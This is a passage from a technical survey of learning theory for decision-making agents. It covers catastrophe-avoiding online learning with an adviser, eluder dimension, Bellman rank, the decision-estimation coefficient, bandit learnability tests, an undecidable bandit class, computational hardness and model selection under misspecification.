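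Kosoy's result covers environments with finitely many states, and Plaut and colleagues note that the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Given enough time, an agent in such an environment could ask for advice about every state. But an agent that never sees exactly the same situation twice has to judge whether old advice applies to a new case.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem by defining the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The overall chance is the product of these payoffs, so a low average risk isn't enough. A risk of 0.1% in each of 1,000 rounds leaves only a 37% chance of getting through all of them. They therefore require that, as the number of rounds grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the adviser's goes to zero, and so does the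 share of rounds in which the agent asks the adviser for help.

Advice is assumed to carry over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the advice for one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L. The agent observes only the adviser's answers, not the risks themselves.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces a million situations, each a random number between 0 and 1. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. In the paper's construction, the risky action can cause a catastrophe about once in 40,000 uses. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has no advice about at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. It will take the risky action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000,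 while the adviser would have been certain to avoid it.

The problem becomes solvable if the adviser's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated in one place. If an adversary picks the situations, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement. The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the adviser would do, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the adviser has recommended the same action in a similar situation, and asks the adviser if not. This limits the harm from each mistake.

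Plaut and colleagues (2025) extended this to MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the adviser's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. The proof relies on the agent never seeing the risks, so that it behaves the same way whatever they are. The earlier bound therefore holds for all permissible risks at once, including ones chosen to represent the chances of moving to better or worse states.

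The agent can be extremely slow to become self-sufficient. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions it asks over T rounds grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring other factors, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and 534,000 when n = 10. At the rate for n = 10, halving the share of rounds in which the agent asks takes about four million times as many rounds. The agent also learns only to match its adviser, so if the adviser is careless, the agent will be too.

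### Decisions that come only once

Kosoy believes that regret bounds are still the right standard for an intelligent agent. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she claims that the average regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must vanish in the limit under some natural prior. In an online exchange about her research agenda, a critic argued that this standard doesn't suit decisions a civilisation can make only once.

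Kosoy used the two buttons to ask which assumption about the world could exclude X or Y, since no learnable class contains both. The critic would exclude neither, and would give the agent a good prior and have it maximise expected utility. The critic gave the example of an agent that draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were real. If the agent assigns a 5% probability to an environment in which nuclear war is beneficial, it starts a war in 5% of its draws. Kosoy replied that the agent would probably discard that hypothesis early on, because its initial policy would do worst in that environment, but she only suggested how one might formalise this.

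She had two objections to relying on a prior. First, finding even an approximately optimal policy for a given prior seems computationally feasible only for some learnable classes, though she had no proof. Second, an agent with a bad prior may never discover its mistake. For example, if it thinks lifting its left arm could send it to hell, it never lifts the arm. The critic answered that evolution selects priors that suit the world, but agreed that the existence of a simple prior that works still needs explaining.

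They also disagreed about how humanity has avoided traps so far. Kosoy tentatively suggested that a single person or small group has rarely been able to ruin everyone, so each human life resembles an episode after which others can carry on. The critic pointed to nuclear deterrence and the phasing out of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as cases where people avoided disaster by reasoning. Kosoy answered that people acted on CFCs only after some damage was visible, and that they can't wait for visible damage when they have to handle a risk correctly the first time.

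Adding an adviser doesn't fully settle the dispute. The critic doubted that a sensible adviser would stay reliable in situations the agent had created, such as a half-built nuclear reactor that the adviser doesn't understand. Kosoy proposed that the adviser and the agent both record their reasoning in a shared diary, so that neither would start a project without an explanation the other could follow.

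The two standards conflict less than the exchange suggests. In a countable learnable class, the policies with the lowest average shortfall under a suitable prior also have a shortfall that approaches zero in every environment. The designer has to choose between narrowing the class and trusting the prior only when the class contains traps like the two buttons. Both choices depend on knowledge that the agent can't safely acquire by trial and error.

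## Testing whether a model class is learnable

Even an agent that can start over after every mistake may be unable to learn, for example when only one of infinitely many actions gives a reward. A designer would like to know from the model class, before collecting data, whether learning is possible. For yes-or-no prediction, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, which gives a simple test. Researchers have spent more than a decade looking for an equally good test for decisions. They have found several conditions that guarantee learnability and an exact test for noisy bandit problems, but they have proved that nothing quite like the VC dimension can work in general.

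### Conditions that guarantee learnability

The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, limits how often an action's payoff can surprise the agent. An action's payoff is undetermined if two environments in the class agree on every action tried so far but disagree on this one. Without noise, the eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's payoff is undetermined just before the agent tries it. The full definition replaces exact agreement with a limit on the total squared difference between the two environments' payoffs for the actions already tried.

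For example, the advertiser from earlier has a million adverts, and each advert's payoff is a weighted sum of 20 known features. Once the advertiser has tried 20 adverts with linearly independent features, it can calculate the payoff of every other advert, so the eluder dimension is 20. If the adverts' payoffs were unrelated, the eluder dimension would be a million.

Without noise, a finite eluder dimension is enough for learnability. An optimistic agent tries the best action in the most favourable environment that fits its data. If the payoff is as high as predicted, no other action can be better, because the real environment also fits the data. If the payoff is lower, the earlier data had not determined it, because the chosen environment and the real one give the same payoff for every earlier action. The advertiser can make this mistake at most 20 times, so 21 trials are enough. With noise,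 the number of trials also grows with 1/ε² and the logarithm of the size of the class.

A class can have a large eluder dimension and still be easy to learn. Suppose one of 1,000 actions pays 1 and the others pay 0, and the payoff of an extra action identifies the good one. The eluder dimension is at least 999, because it depends on the least helpful order of trying the actions. But an agent that tries the extra action first needs no other trials.

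Bellman rank, which Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends this idea to problems with many steps. The agent starts with a list of candidate value functions, each of which predicts the total future reward of every action in every state. One of the candidates is correct. A candidate's Bellman error at a step is the difference between its prediction for that step and the sum of the reward at that step and its prediction for the next.

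Each step has a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error at that step if the agent has followed the policy up to then. The Bellman rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows in any of these tables.

Suppose a clinic takes a detailed scan of each patient every month, and no two scans are identical. Each scan reveals one of ten underlying conditions, and only the condition and the treatment affect what happens next. A policy therefore affects a month's entries only through how common each condition is that month. Every row for that month is a weighted sum of the same ten rows, so the Bellman rank is at most 10, even though no state ever repeats.

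The clinic can again be optimistic and follow the candidate that predicts the highest total reward. If the resulting policy earns less than predicted, the candidate must have a nonzero error in some month. The clinic then drops every candidate with a nonzero error in that month under that policy. If a surviving candidate later fails in the same month, the row for its policy can't be a weighted sum of the rows from that month's earlier failures, because the candidate's error is zero in all the earlier rows but not in the new one. With exact error measurements, there would be at most 10 failures for each month, or 100 over ten months. With estimated errors, the number of episodes is polynomial in the rank, the horizon, the number of actions and 1/ε, and grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

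### The decision-estimation coefficient

The eluder dimension and Bellman rank can show that a class is learnable, but not that it is unlearnable. The decision-estimation coefficient gives bounds in both directions. Foster and colleagues define its PAC version as the value of a game. A reference model Ē stands for the agent's current estimate of the environment. The agent picks two probability distributions over decisions, q for exploring and p for the final decision. An opponent then picks an environment E from M that exploring with q can barely distinguish from Ē, but in which decisions drawn from p do badly:

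dec_r(M, Ē) = min over p, q of max over E of avg_p[U*(E) − U(π, E)], subject to avg_q[H²(E(π), Ē(π))] ≤ r².

Here avg_p and avg_q are averages over decisions π drawn from p and q. H² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible observations. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. The radius r limits how different E and Ē can look. If no environment is within the limit, the value is zero. The coefficient of the whole class, dec_r(M), is the largest value over all reference models that are mixtures of environments in M.

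For r about √(1/T), every algorithm has an expected shortfall after T rounds of at least the order of dec_r(M) in some environment, provided the coefficient is not too small compared with r. The evidence from T rounds adds up to about Tr², which is about 1 at this radius, so the two environments still produce largely overlapping data, like the two nearly fair coins in the earlier lower bound. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm whose shortfall is at most dec_r(M) with high probability, for r about √(log|M|/T).

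The algorithm solves the game again in every round. It estimates the environment from the data so far, uses the estimate as the reference model, finds the best p and q, and tries a decision drawn from q. The estimates are accurate on average, but any one of them may be poor. The algorithm therefore picks a few rounds at random, collects fresh data with each round's q, and keeps the round whose estimate best matches the fresh data. It draws its final decision from that round's p.

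An agent with K unrelated actions that pay 0 or 1 can explore them all equally often. The squared distance for any one action is then at most Kr², so the action's payoff rate is within r√K of its rate in the reference model. If the agent chooses the best action in the reference model, its shortfall is at most 2r√K.

The agent can't do much better. Suppose every action in the reference model pays off half the time. For any p and q the agent picks, some action has probability at most 2/K under both. The opponent raises that action's payoff rate by r√(K/2). Raising a rate of 50% by Δ adds about Δ² to the squared distance, and the agent explores this action at most 2/K of the time, so the average squared distance stays within r². The agent also rarely chooses this action, so when K is large the agent's expected shortfall is close to r√(K/2).

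The coefficient is therefore of order r√K. With r = √(1/T), the shortfall can't fall to ε until T is of order K/ε². Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved the same growth directly.

Suppose that one of K actions has a higher reward than the others, and that the agent can also run a test that gives no reward. Each run has a 10% chance of revealing the best action. The agent can put all of q's probability on the test and none of p's. If r² is at most 0.05, at most one environment is close enough to any given reference model. The agent chooses that environment's best action, so the coefficient is zero.

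Ignoring constants, the lower bound for this class is 10 trials and the upper bound is 10 ln K, or about 138 for a million actions. In fact, running the test 29 times is enough to identify the best action with probability 95%, however many actions there are. An agent that had to use the same distribution for learning and choosing, as in the regret version of the game, would lose payoff every time it ran the test.

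### The gap between the bounds

The upper bound contains the factor log|M| because the algorithm estimates the whole environment, not only the best decision. If a class has infinitely many environments but only d adjustable parameters, a factor of about d replaces log|M|. This factor is necessary for some classes but not for others.

*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which payoffs are weighted sums of d features and the agent can choose from infinitely many combinations of features. The coefficient gives a lower bound of order d/ε² trials, but the agent needs order d²/ε². For 20 unrelated actions and for adverts with 20 features, the coefficient and the estimation factor are of the same order, so the bounds are the same too. The table gives the number of trials for ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

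| Class | Lower bound | Upper bound | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unrelated actions | 8,000 | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| Unlimited adverts with 20 features | 8,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

The coefficient and the estimation factor therefore can't determine the sample size, even up to a constant. Brukhim and colleagues point out that the gap between the bounds can be arbitrarily large. Chen and colleagues close this gap, up to polynomial factors, for classes that contain every mixture of their environments.

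In *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025) describe the gap as largely unsolved. In problems with many steps, they reduce it by estimating only value functions. Many environments can share the same value function, so there may be far fewer value functions than environments.

The lower bound can still rule classes out. Suppose a designer knows only that the values of actions under the best policy are weighted sums of d features. Foster and colleagues obtain a lower bound on regret that grows exponentially with the smaller of d and the horizon, so a small number of unknown weights does not guarantee that an agent can learn quickly. If nothing in the environment is random, the lower bound is only of order d.

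### No dimension works for every bandit class

To prove that a class has VC dimension at least d, it is enough to give d points and 2^d rules from the class that label those points in every possible way. In 2019, Shai Ben-David and colleagues generalized this property into a definition of dimension. Under their definition, whenever a class has dimension at least d, finitely many points and the values that members of the class take there must be enough to prove it. The eluder dimension also meets this definition. Brukhim and colleagues prove that no dimension of this kind can determine which noiseless bandit classes are learnable.

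To prove this, take any proposed dimension and a class whose dimension is at least d. By definition, the payoffs of finitely many actions are enough to establish this bound. Pick an action outside that set and, in every environment, replace its payoff with a number that encodes the best action. The payoffs in the set haven't changed, so the new class still has dimension at least d. But the agent now needs only two trials, as in the earlier example.

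A high dimension never implies that a class is hard to learn, since d can be as large as the proposed dimension allows. The construction also works for finite classes, where the question is how many trials the agent needs.

The same change would not make a class easier to learn in supervised prediction, where the learner, unlike a bandit agent, cannot choose which points it sees. Even if we added a point whose label describes the whole rule, a PAC guarantee would have to hold for every distribution, including those under which that point never appears.

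The theorem doesn't rule out quantities like the decision-estimation coefficient, which depend on the whole class, including the added action. It also requires at least as many possible payoffs as actions, because otherwise there wouldn't be a distinct payoff to identify each action.

### When each payoff carries little information

A payoff of 0 or 1 holds too little information to identify one action out of a thousand, and for noiseless problems with such payoffs, Hanneke and Yang found a simple test of learnability. The test uses the maximin volume, v, which is the highest probability of a payoff of 1 that an agent can guarantee by picking an action at random from a single distribution, across all environments where some action gives that payoff. The class is learnable if and only if v is above zero. To keep the expected shortfall at or below ε, the agent needs at least (1 − ε)/v − 1 trials,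 and about ln(1/ε)/v are enough. If exactly one of ten actions gives a payoff of 1, and it could be any of them, v is 1/10, and for ε = 0.05 the bounds are 9 and 29.

The agent may have to randomise. Suppose the actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, and in each environment all but finitely many give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. If the agent tries numbers in a fixed order, there is an environment in which its first million trials all give 0. If it picks a number at random, it gets a reward of 1 with probability 1.

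Noise also limits how much the agent can learn from one payoff. In 2024, Hanneke and Wang proved that a similar test works for bandit problems with arbitrary bounded noise. Their measure, the generalized maximin volume, is

γ_ε(M) = max over P of min over E of Pr[U*(E) − U(π, E) ≤ ε], with π drawn from P.

The class is learnable if and only if γ_ε is above zero for every ε > 0. This means that a blind guess, drawn from a suitable distribution, must have some minimum chance of being near-optimal, whichever environment is real. This condition is sufficient because the agent can draw enough actions at random that at least one is probably near-optimal, then compare them by repeated trials. For K actions, γ_ε is at least 1/K, while for the class with one rewarding action among infinitely many, it is zero. Chen and colleagues use the reciprocal of γ_ε, which they call the fractional covering number.

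The condition is necessary because any learner that succeeds after T trials with payoffs of 0 or 1 can be turned into a blind guesser by replacing each payoff with the result of a fair coin toss. With probability 2^(−T), whatever the environment, all T tosses match the payoffs the learner would have received, and it makes the same final choice as it would with real data. The blind guesser therefore succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ)2^(−T), so T must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/γ_ε). *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* uses the same argument.

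The upper bound is of order 1/(γε²), ignoring logarithmic factors and with γ measured at half the tolerance, so it is exponentially larger than the lower bound. Suppose one of 1,048,576 actions always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. For δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 20 trials, but the agent needs about 996,000.

A second class has 20 more actions, one for each binary digit of the good action's number. Each added action gives a reward 75% of the time if its digit is 1 and 25% of the time if it is 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, 48 trials of each added action, or 960 in total, are enough to identify all the digits with probability 95%. But γ is the same for both classes, because the added actions are never near-optimal.

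### How much noise matters

The definition of γ doesn't include the noise level, which can greatly change the number of trials needed. In the class from Brukhim and colleagues described earlier, where a special action identifies the best of K others, γ is 1/K at every noise level. If the variance of the noise, σ², is below about K^(−2/3), one trial is enough to identify the best action with probability 75%. Above that level, the agent needs about K^(2/3)σ² trials, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million actions, this threshold is a standard deviation of about 0.01. With infinitely many actions, a class that needs only one trial without noise can become unlearnable when even very small normally distributed noise is added, as in the earlier example where action 0 identified the environment.

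In a finite class, sufficiently small noise does almost no harm, because the agent can round each noisy payoff to the nearest possible value and proceed as if there were no noise. For example, suppose the agent needs two trials without noise, and the possible payoffs of each action are at least 0.01 apart. Brukhim and colleagues showed that two trials are still enough if the standard deviation of the noise is below about 0.0024, although the agent's failure probability may rise by 0.05. They leave open how the number of trials depends on the noise level in general.

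Payoffs that change over time require a stricter test. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* proves that a class is learnable against an adversary who can change the payoffs in every round if and only if γ_ε stays above zero when M is enlarged to include all mixtures of its environments. Suppose the actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, and in every environment exactly half of them pay 1 and the rest pay 0. Then γ is 1/2, and a fixed environment is easy to learn. But an adversary can switch at random between two environments that disagree on every action except one. That action always pays 1, and every other action pays 1 half the time. The agent cannot find that action among infinitely many, so the class is unlearnable against this adversary.

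### A class that the axioms leave undecided

When payoffs are noiseless and can be any number between 0 and 1, learnability can depend on the axioms of mathematics. Hanneke and Yang define a bandit class whose learnability is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The class is learnable or unlearnable depending on which further axioms are added, and either choice is consistent with ZFC.

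The proof starts from a learning problem that Ben-David and colleagues studied in 2019. An unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. After seeing a sample, the learner has to name a finite set that contains nearly all the probability. Naming only the numbers in the sample isn't enough, because the distribution may be spread over far more numbers than the sample contains.

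Whether a learner can do this depends on how many real numbers there are. The continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it holds, we can order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each number x has only countably many before it. For each x, we can then list these predecessors as first, second, third and so on.

The learner takes the number x in its sample that comes last in this order, and then the other sampled number y furthest down x's list. It returns x and everything on x's list up to y. This set is finite and contains the whole sample, but x and y alone determine it. The compression argument used earlier for paths around a barrier therefore applies, and 281 samples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. But ZFC also allows the set of real numbers to be so much larger that no learner succeeds with any fixed sample size.

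Hanneke and Yang turn this into a bandit problem with two groups of actions. Each action in the first group corresponds to a finite set, and its payoff increases with the probability that the set contains. The payoffs in the second group are chosen so that trying a random action from that group amounts to drawing a sample from the distribution. Finding a near-optimal action is then possible only if it is possible to name a good set.

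They conclude that a complete, explicit and simple test for all bandit classes probably can't exist, and that researchers should look for tests for particular families, such as those with payoffs of 0 or 1. Brukhim and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on any such choice of axioms. No dimension works even if we consider only classes whose learnability ZFC can settle.

### Finite classes

The undecidable class has as many actions as there are real numbers, and its learner relies on an ordering that nobody could program. In practice, prices come in whole cents and computers store a limited number of digits, so the number of actions is finite. Every bandit class with finitely many actions is learnable because the agent can try each action often enough, but the designer still needs to know how many trials that takes.

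In *Decidability of Sample Complexity of PAC Learning in finite setting*, Gandolfi (2020) proves that a computer can in principle calculate the exact sample size needed for PAC prediction and for Ben-David and colleagues' problem, as long as there is a fixed limit on how many points the distribution can cover. With two points, Ben-David and colleagues' problem is the same as betting on a coin. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Gandolfi gives an exact sample size of 539, while the standard upper bound is 1,199. But the number of computing steps grows at least doubly exponentially with the number of points, so the method is practical only for very small problems.

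For larger classes, the designer usually has to settle for upper and lower bounds.

### Few trials can still require too much computation

Knowing that a class is learnable doesn't provide a practical way to learn it, even in yes-or-no prediction. In *Uniform Computability of PAC Learning*, Brattka and Chirache (2026) study programs that receive a list of the label patterns that occur in a class and must construct a learner that always outputs a rule from that class. No program can do this for every class, even if it also receives an upper bound on the VC dimension. At best, it can produce a series of attempts that converge to a correct learner.

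In bandit problems, even a finite class that needs only two trials can be too hard for a computer. Brukhim and colleagues construct such a class from the satisfiability problem, in which one has to decide whether some assignment of true or false to n variables makes a logical formula true. The class has three kinds of actions:

- The first action's payoff, between 1/4 and 1/2, encodes a formula.
- There is one action for each of the 2^n assignments. All of them pay 0 except the first assignment that makes the formula true, whose small payoff encodes a number c.
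- There are 2^n numbered actions, of which only number c pays 1.

The class also includes environments in which every action except the first pays 0. An agent with unlimited computing power tries the first action, reads the formula and searches for an assignment that makes it true. If there is none, the first action is the best. Otherwise, the agent tries the assignment it found. If that pays 0, the first action is the best. If it doesn't pay 0, the agent reads c and chooses that action. Two trials are always enough, but with 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments to search.

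A fast learner for this class would solve the satisfiability problem. Given any formula, one can run the learner, answer its first kind of query with the encoded formula, and answer every other query with 0 until it tries an assignment that makes the formula true. The learner has almost no chance of guessing c among 2^n numbers, so if a satisfying assignment exists, it has to try one in at least half of all runs. Declaring the formula satisfiable only when the learner tries such an assignment would give a randomised polynomial-time method that recognises a satisfiable formula at least half the time and never wrongly declares a formula satisfiable. RP is the class of problems with such a method. Since every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, RP would equal NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

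For this class, an agent can quickly do the three tasks that learning algorithms are usually built from: find an environment that fits the data, predict payoffs from past data, and find the best action in a fully described environment. If the agent has seen only the formula and zeros, it can fit them without solving the formula, by choosing the environment in which every other action has payoff zero. The hard part is deciding which action to try next. With noise of standard deviation 1, the agent can learn a similar class in about n² trials, but the computation is just as hard.

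## Choosing the model class

Every sample size so far depends on a class the designer fixed before collecting any data. A smaller class needs less data but is more likely to exclude the real environment, or every decision that works well there.

The designer can narrow the decisions, the environments, or both. Suppose she narrows the decisions to a list. Write U_L for the expected utility of the best decision on the list and π̂ for the one the agent chooses. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

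U* − U(π̂) = [U* − U_L] + [U_L − U(π̂)].

The first part, the approximation error, comes from the limits of what the list can express, and more data can't reduce it. The second, the estimation error, comes from having limited data. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes choosing a class as balancing the two. Narrowing the set of environments is riskier. If the real environment lies outside the class, the bound on the estimation error may fail too, because the agent interprets its data under a false assumption.

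### What a larger class costs

When each data point shows every payoff, increasing the number of candidate decisions from ten to 10,000 raises the number of data points required from 4,794 to 10,320 at ε = δ = 0.05. With 4,794 data points, the formula limits the estimation error to 0.05 for the short list and 0.073 for the long one. The long list therefore gives a better guarantee if its best decision beats the short list's best by more than about 0.023.

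If the agent has to try unrelated actions one at a time, the number of trials needed for equal sampling rises from 20,780 to 48.8 million. Even with the best possible procedure, the number rises about a thousandfold, so an extra action has to look much more promising before it is worth including.

The list of possible decisions also grows very fast when a decision can depend on information. Suppose a farmer decides each evening whether to cover the crops, and can work out the next day what either choice would have earned. A rule based on three yes-or-no weather readings gives a choice for each of eight combinations, so there are 256 possible rules, and 7,388 evenings are enough to choose among them. With ten readings there are 1,024 combinations and 2^1,024 rules, and the farmer needs about 571,000 evenings. With only 7,388 evenings, the bound would be 0.44 instead of 0.05, so by this measure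 the seven extra readings are worth using only if they could raise utility by about 0.39.

In *Coarse Decision Making and Overfitting* (2014), Nabil Al-Najjar and Mallesh Pai argue that rational people may choose coarse rules for this reason when they lack data, even if they could easily apply finer ones.

Two people who both use sensible simplified models can keep different beliefs even if they see the same data and know each other's models. Al-Najjar (2009), in *Decision Makers as Statisticians*, studied people who use statistical models to draw uniform inferences from independent data. He showed that different models can remain consistent with the evidence even as the data grow without bound.

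Suppose one farmer sorts nights by temperature and wind, and another by cloud and humidity. The first finds frost on 30% of cold, windy nights, and the second finds it on 60% of clear, dry ones. Tonight is all four, so the first farmer estimates a 30% chance of frost and the second 60%. More records would make both estimates more precise but would not make them agree. The farmers could sort nights by all four readings together, but with hundreds of readings there would be far more combinations than recorded nights.

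### Letting the data choose

A designer can order several classes by size and use the data to choose among them. Vladimir Vapnik's method for this, structural risk minimisation, gives each class a margin of error that grows with its size. A decision from a larger class is chosen only if it does better on the data by enough to offset the wider margin.

Suppose the m-th list contains 10^m decisions, including all those on the earlier lists, and every data point shows every payoff. The agent allows list m a failure probability of δ/2^m, so the total is at most δ. If m is the first list that contains a decision, that decision's margin after n data points is

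B_m = √(ln(2 · 10^m · 2^m/δ)/(2n)).

The agent picks the decision π̂ with the highest average payoff minus margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the margins are valid. By the same argument as for the pessimistic agent with a fixed log, any decision π that first appears on list m then satisfies

U(π̂) ≥ U(π) − 2B_m.

For ε = δ = 0.05, an agent needs 5,348 data points to match the best decision on the first list and 12,538 to match the best on the fourth. If it knew in advance which list to use, it would need 4,794 and 10,320, respectively.

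The agent can use infinitely many lists, and can even treat each decision as its own list. If it describes decisions in a code where no description is the beginning of another, it can assign 2^(−L) of the failure probability to a decision with an L-bit description. Each extra bit then requires about 555 more data points, and matching a 20-bit decision takes about 14,000.

The same method works for some classes that are not PAC learnable, such as the class of all finite unions of intervals. For these classes the guarantee is only pointwise, so it gives no sample size in advance. The agent gets a valid lower bound on the utility of its choice, but it can't tell whether a decision on a much later list would be better.

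### Processes that a computer can generate quickly

The amount of data needed can also depend on the complexity of the process that generates it. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that sees a sequence of T instances and predicts the label of each before being told the correct one. The instances can depend on one another in any way. For example, they could describe the weather on successive days.

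If the sequence of papayas is unrestricted, even softness cutoffs are unlearnable. An adversary can keep presenting papayas whose softness lies between the softest one known to be bad and the firmest one known to be tasty, and the learner is then wrong about half the time.

Voitovych and colleagues assume instead that some computer program generates the instances within a known polynomial time limit. They prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, one algorithm works for all such processes at once. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the process, the expected number of mistakes is at most of order

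d log T + d · 2^K · K².

The algorithm doesn't have to find this program. It draws imaginary sequences from a fixed distribution that gives every sequence at least about 2^(−K)/K² times its probability under the real process. It then fits a rule to each way that rules in the class could label the imaginary instances, which produces a finite list of rules. In each round the algorithm picks a rule from the list at random, favouring those that have made few mistakes.

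The bound grows very quickly with K. Ignoring constants, the second term is about 100,000 mistakes per unit of VC dimension when K is 10, and about 420 million when K is 20. Another version of the algorithm reduces the factor 2^K · K² to K, but its running time is exponential in T. The result matters mainly because it shows that a learner can do without independent data and doesn't need to know which process generates the data.

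The theorem still requires the correct labelling rule to belong to the class. If that rule isn't a cutoff, a learner that can only generate complete imaginary sequences can make more mistakes than the best cutoff, by a number that grows in proportion to T. The theorem also covers only prediction, because nature draws the whole sequence before the first round and the learner's choices can't affect what it sees.

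### When exploration depends on the class

Structural risk minimisation needs little extra data when the agent sees the payoff of every action, because it can use the same data for every model class. An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it tries has to decide which class to explore for, and it loses reward by exploring for a large class if a small one would have been enough.

Suppose an agent has K = 100 actions and T = 1,000,000 rounds, and suspects that action 1 is the best. An ordinary algorithm has regret of order √(KT), or 10,000, against every action. Tor Lattimore proved in 2015 that if the agent lowers its regret against action 1 to √T, or 1,000, its regret against some other action can rise to order K√T, or 100,000.

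In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's medical history, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action based on that information. *Open Problem* explains that an agent that sees the payoff of every action can compete with the best policy in every class of a nested sequence at once, and the m-th class adds only a term of order log m inside the square root in the regret bound. The paper announced a $300 prize for a similar guarantee, or a proof that none exists, when the agent sees only the payoff of its own action.

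Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that none exists. One version of their example has three actions:

- The safe action always pays 0.55 and reveals nothing.
- Two risky actions pay 0 or 1. Exactly one of them pays in each round, so trying either shows what both would have paid.

The small class contains only the policy "always choose the safe action". The large class adds k policies that use the context to pick one of the risky actions. Either all k earn 0.5 on average, or one of them earns 0.6.

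The agent loses 0.05 relative to the best choice on each risky round if no policy is good, and on each safe round if one is. It would therefore help to know whether a good policy exists before looking for one. Marinov and Zimmert prove that detecting whether there is a good policy takes about as many risky rounds as finding it, on the order of ln k divided by the square of the 0.2 difference between the good policy's success and failure rates. Detection is slow because the luckiest of many useless policies will look good for a while.

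The resulting trade-off has the same form as Lattimore's, with the logarithm of the number of policies in place of K. If this logarithm is 100, an agent that keeps its regret against the small class to 1,000 over a million rounds may have regret of order 100,000 against the large class. Marinov and Zimmert prove the full trade-off for algorithms that choose a policy before looking at the context, but no algorithm of any kind can give the guarantee that *Open Problem* asked for.

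The conflict is less severe if only the final decision counts, because the cost of the risky rounds then doesn't matter.

For some classes, an agent can check whether a larger class is worthwhile before exploring to learn its extra features. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) considers payoffs that are weighted sums of features, with each class adding features to the last. Under certain assumptions about the contexts, an agent can estimate how much a larger class would improve on a smaller one from less data than it needs to learn the weights for either.

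If d features are enough, the regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3)d^(1/3), even though the agent doesn't know d. For ten features and a million rounds, this is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for an agent that knows d. *Interactive Machine Learning* notes that the bound also grows in proportion to the number of actions, and becomes large if some combination of features hardly varies.

An agent can also run several learning algorithms side by side and shift its trials towards the one that does best. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) gives a bound for this approach, averaged over a prior. With M candidate algorithms, the main term is proportional to M√T, so each added candidate raises the bound far more than when payoffs are visible. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) reports tests of such methods on practical deep reinforcement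 learning problems.

### Small errors in the class

Often no class of manageable size contains the real environment, and the designer can only hope that some member comes close. Even then, the agent's regret may never level off. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives a regret bound with an extra term, the product of the number of episodes, the approximation error and a problem-dependent factor. According to the paper, such a term is unavoidable in general because even a learner with perfect information about the best approximation would incur it. If the approximation error adds 0.02 to the regret in each episode, it adds 20,000 over a million episodes, while the regret from learning may grow only like the square root of the number of episodes.

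In problems with many steps, the extra term can also grow quickly with the horizon. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies an objective that penalises policies for departing from a reference policy. There, the extra term is proportional to the number of episodes, the cube of the horizon and the square of the error, so doubling the horizon makes the term eight times as large.

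The error can even grow exponentially when an agent learns the last step first and works backwards, using each step's estimates to learn the one before. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) explains that existing methods for a single step can double the approximation error, and that no method can avoid this in general. Over ten steps, an error of 0.001 can grow to about 1.

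Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, found a different problem, which affects every algorithm. Suppose an agent makes 20 two-way choices, which lead to one of 1,048,576 final states, only one of which gives a reward. The agent knows where every choice leads, and nothing is random. It also has a list of features for each state and knows that a weighted sum of them predicts every state's value to within 0.05.

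The agent in the example still has to search about a million states, even though only the weights seem left to learn. With enough features, the designer of the example can give each final state its own vector of length 1 such that any two are almost perpendicular, with an inner product within 0.05 of zero. If the weights equal the rewarded state's vector, the prediction is 1 for that state and within 0.05 of zero for all the others. Such weights exist wherever the reward is, so knowing that they exist doesn't help the agent find the reward.

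The number of features needed is of order H/ε², where H is the number of steps and ε is the approximation error. Ignoring constants, that is 8,000 features for 20 steps and ε = 0.05. With 40 steps, the number of features doubles to 16,000, while the number of final states rises to about a trillion.

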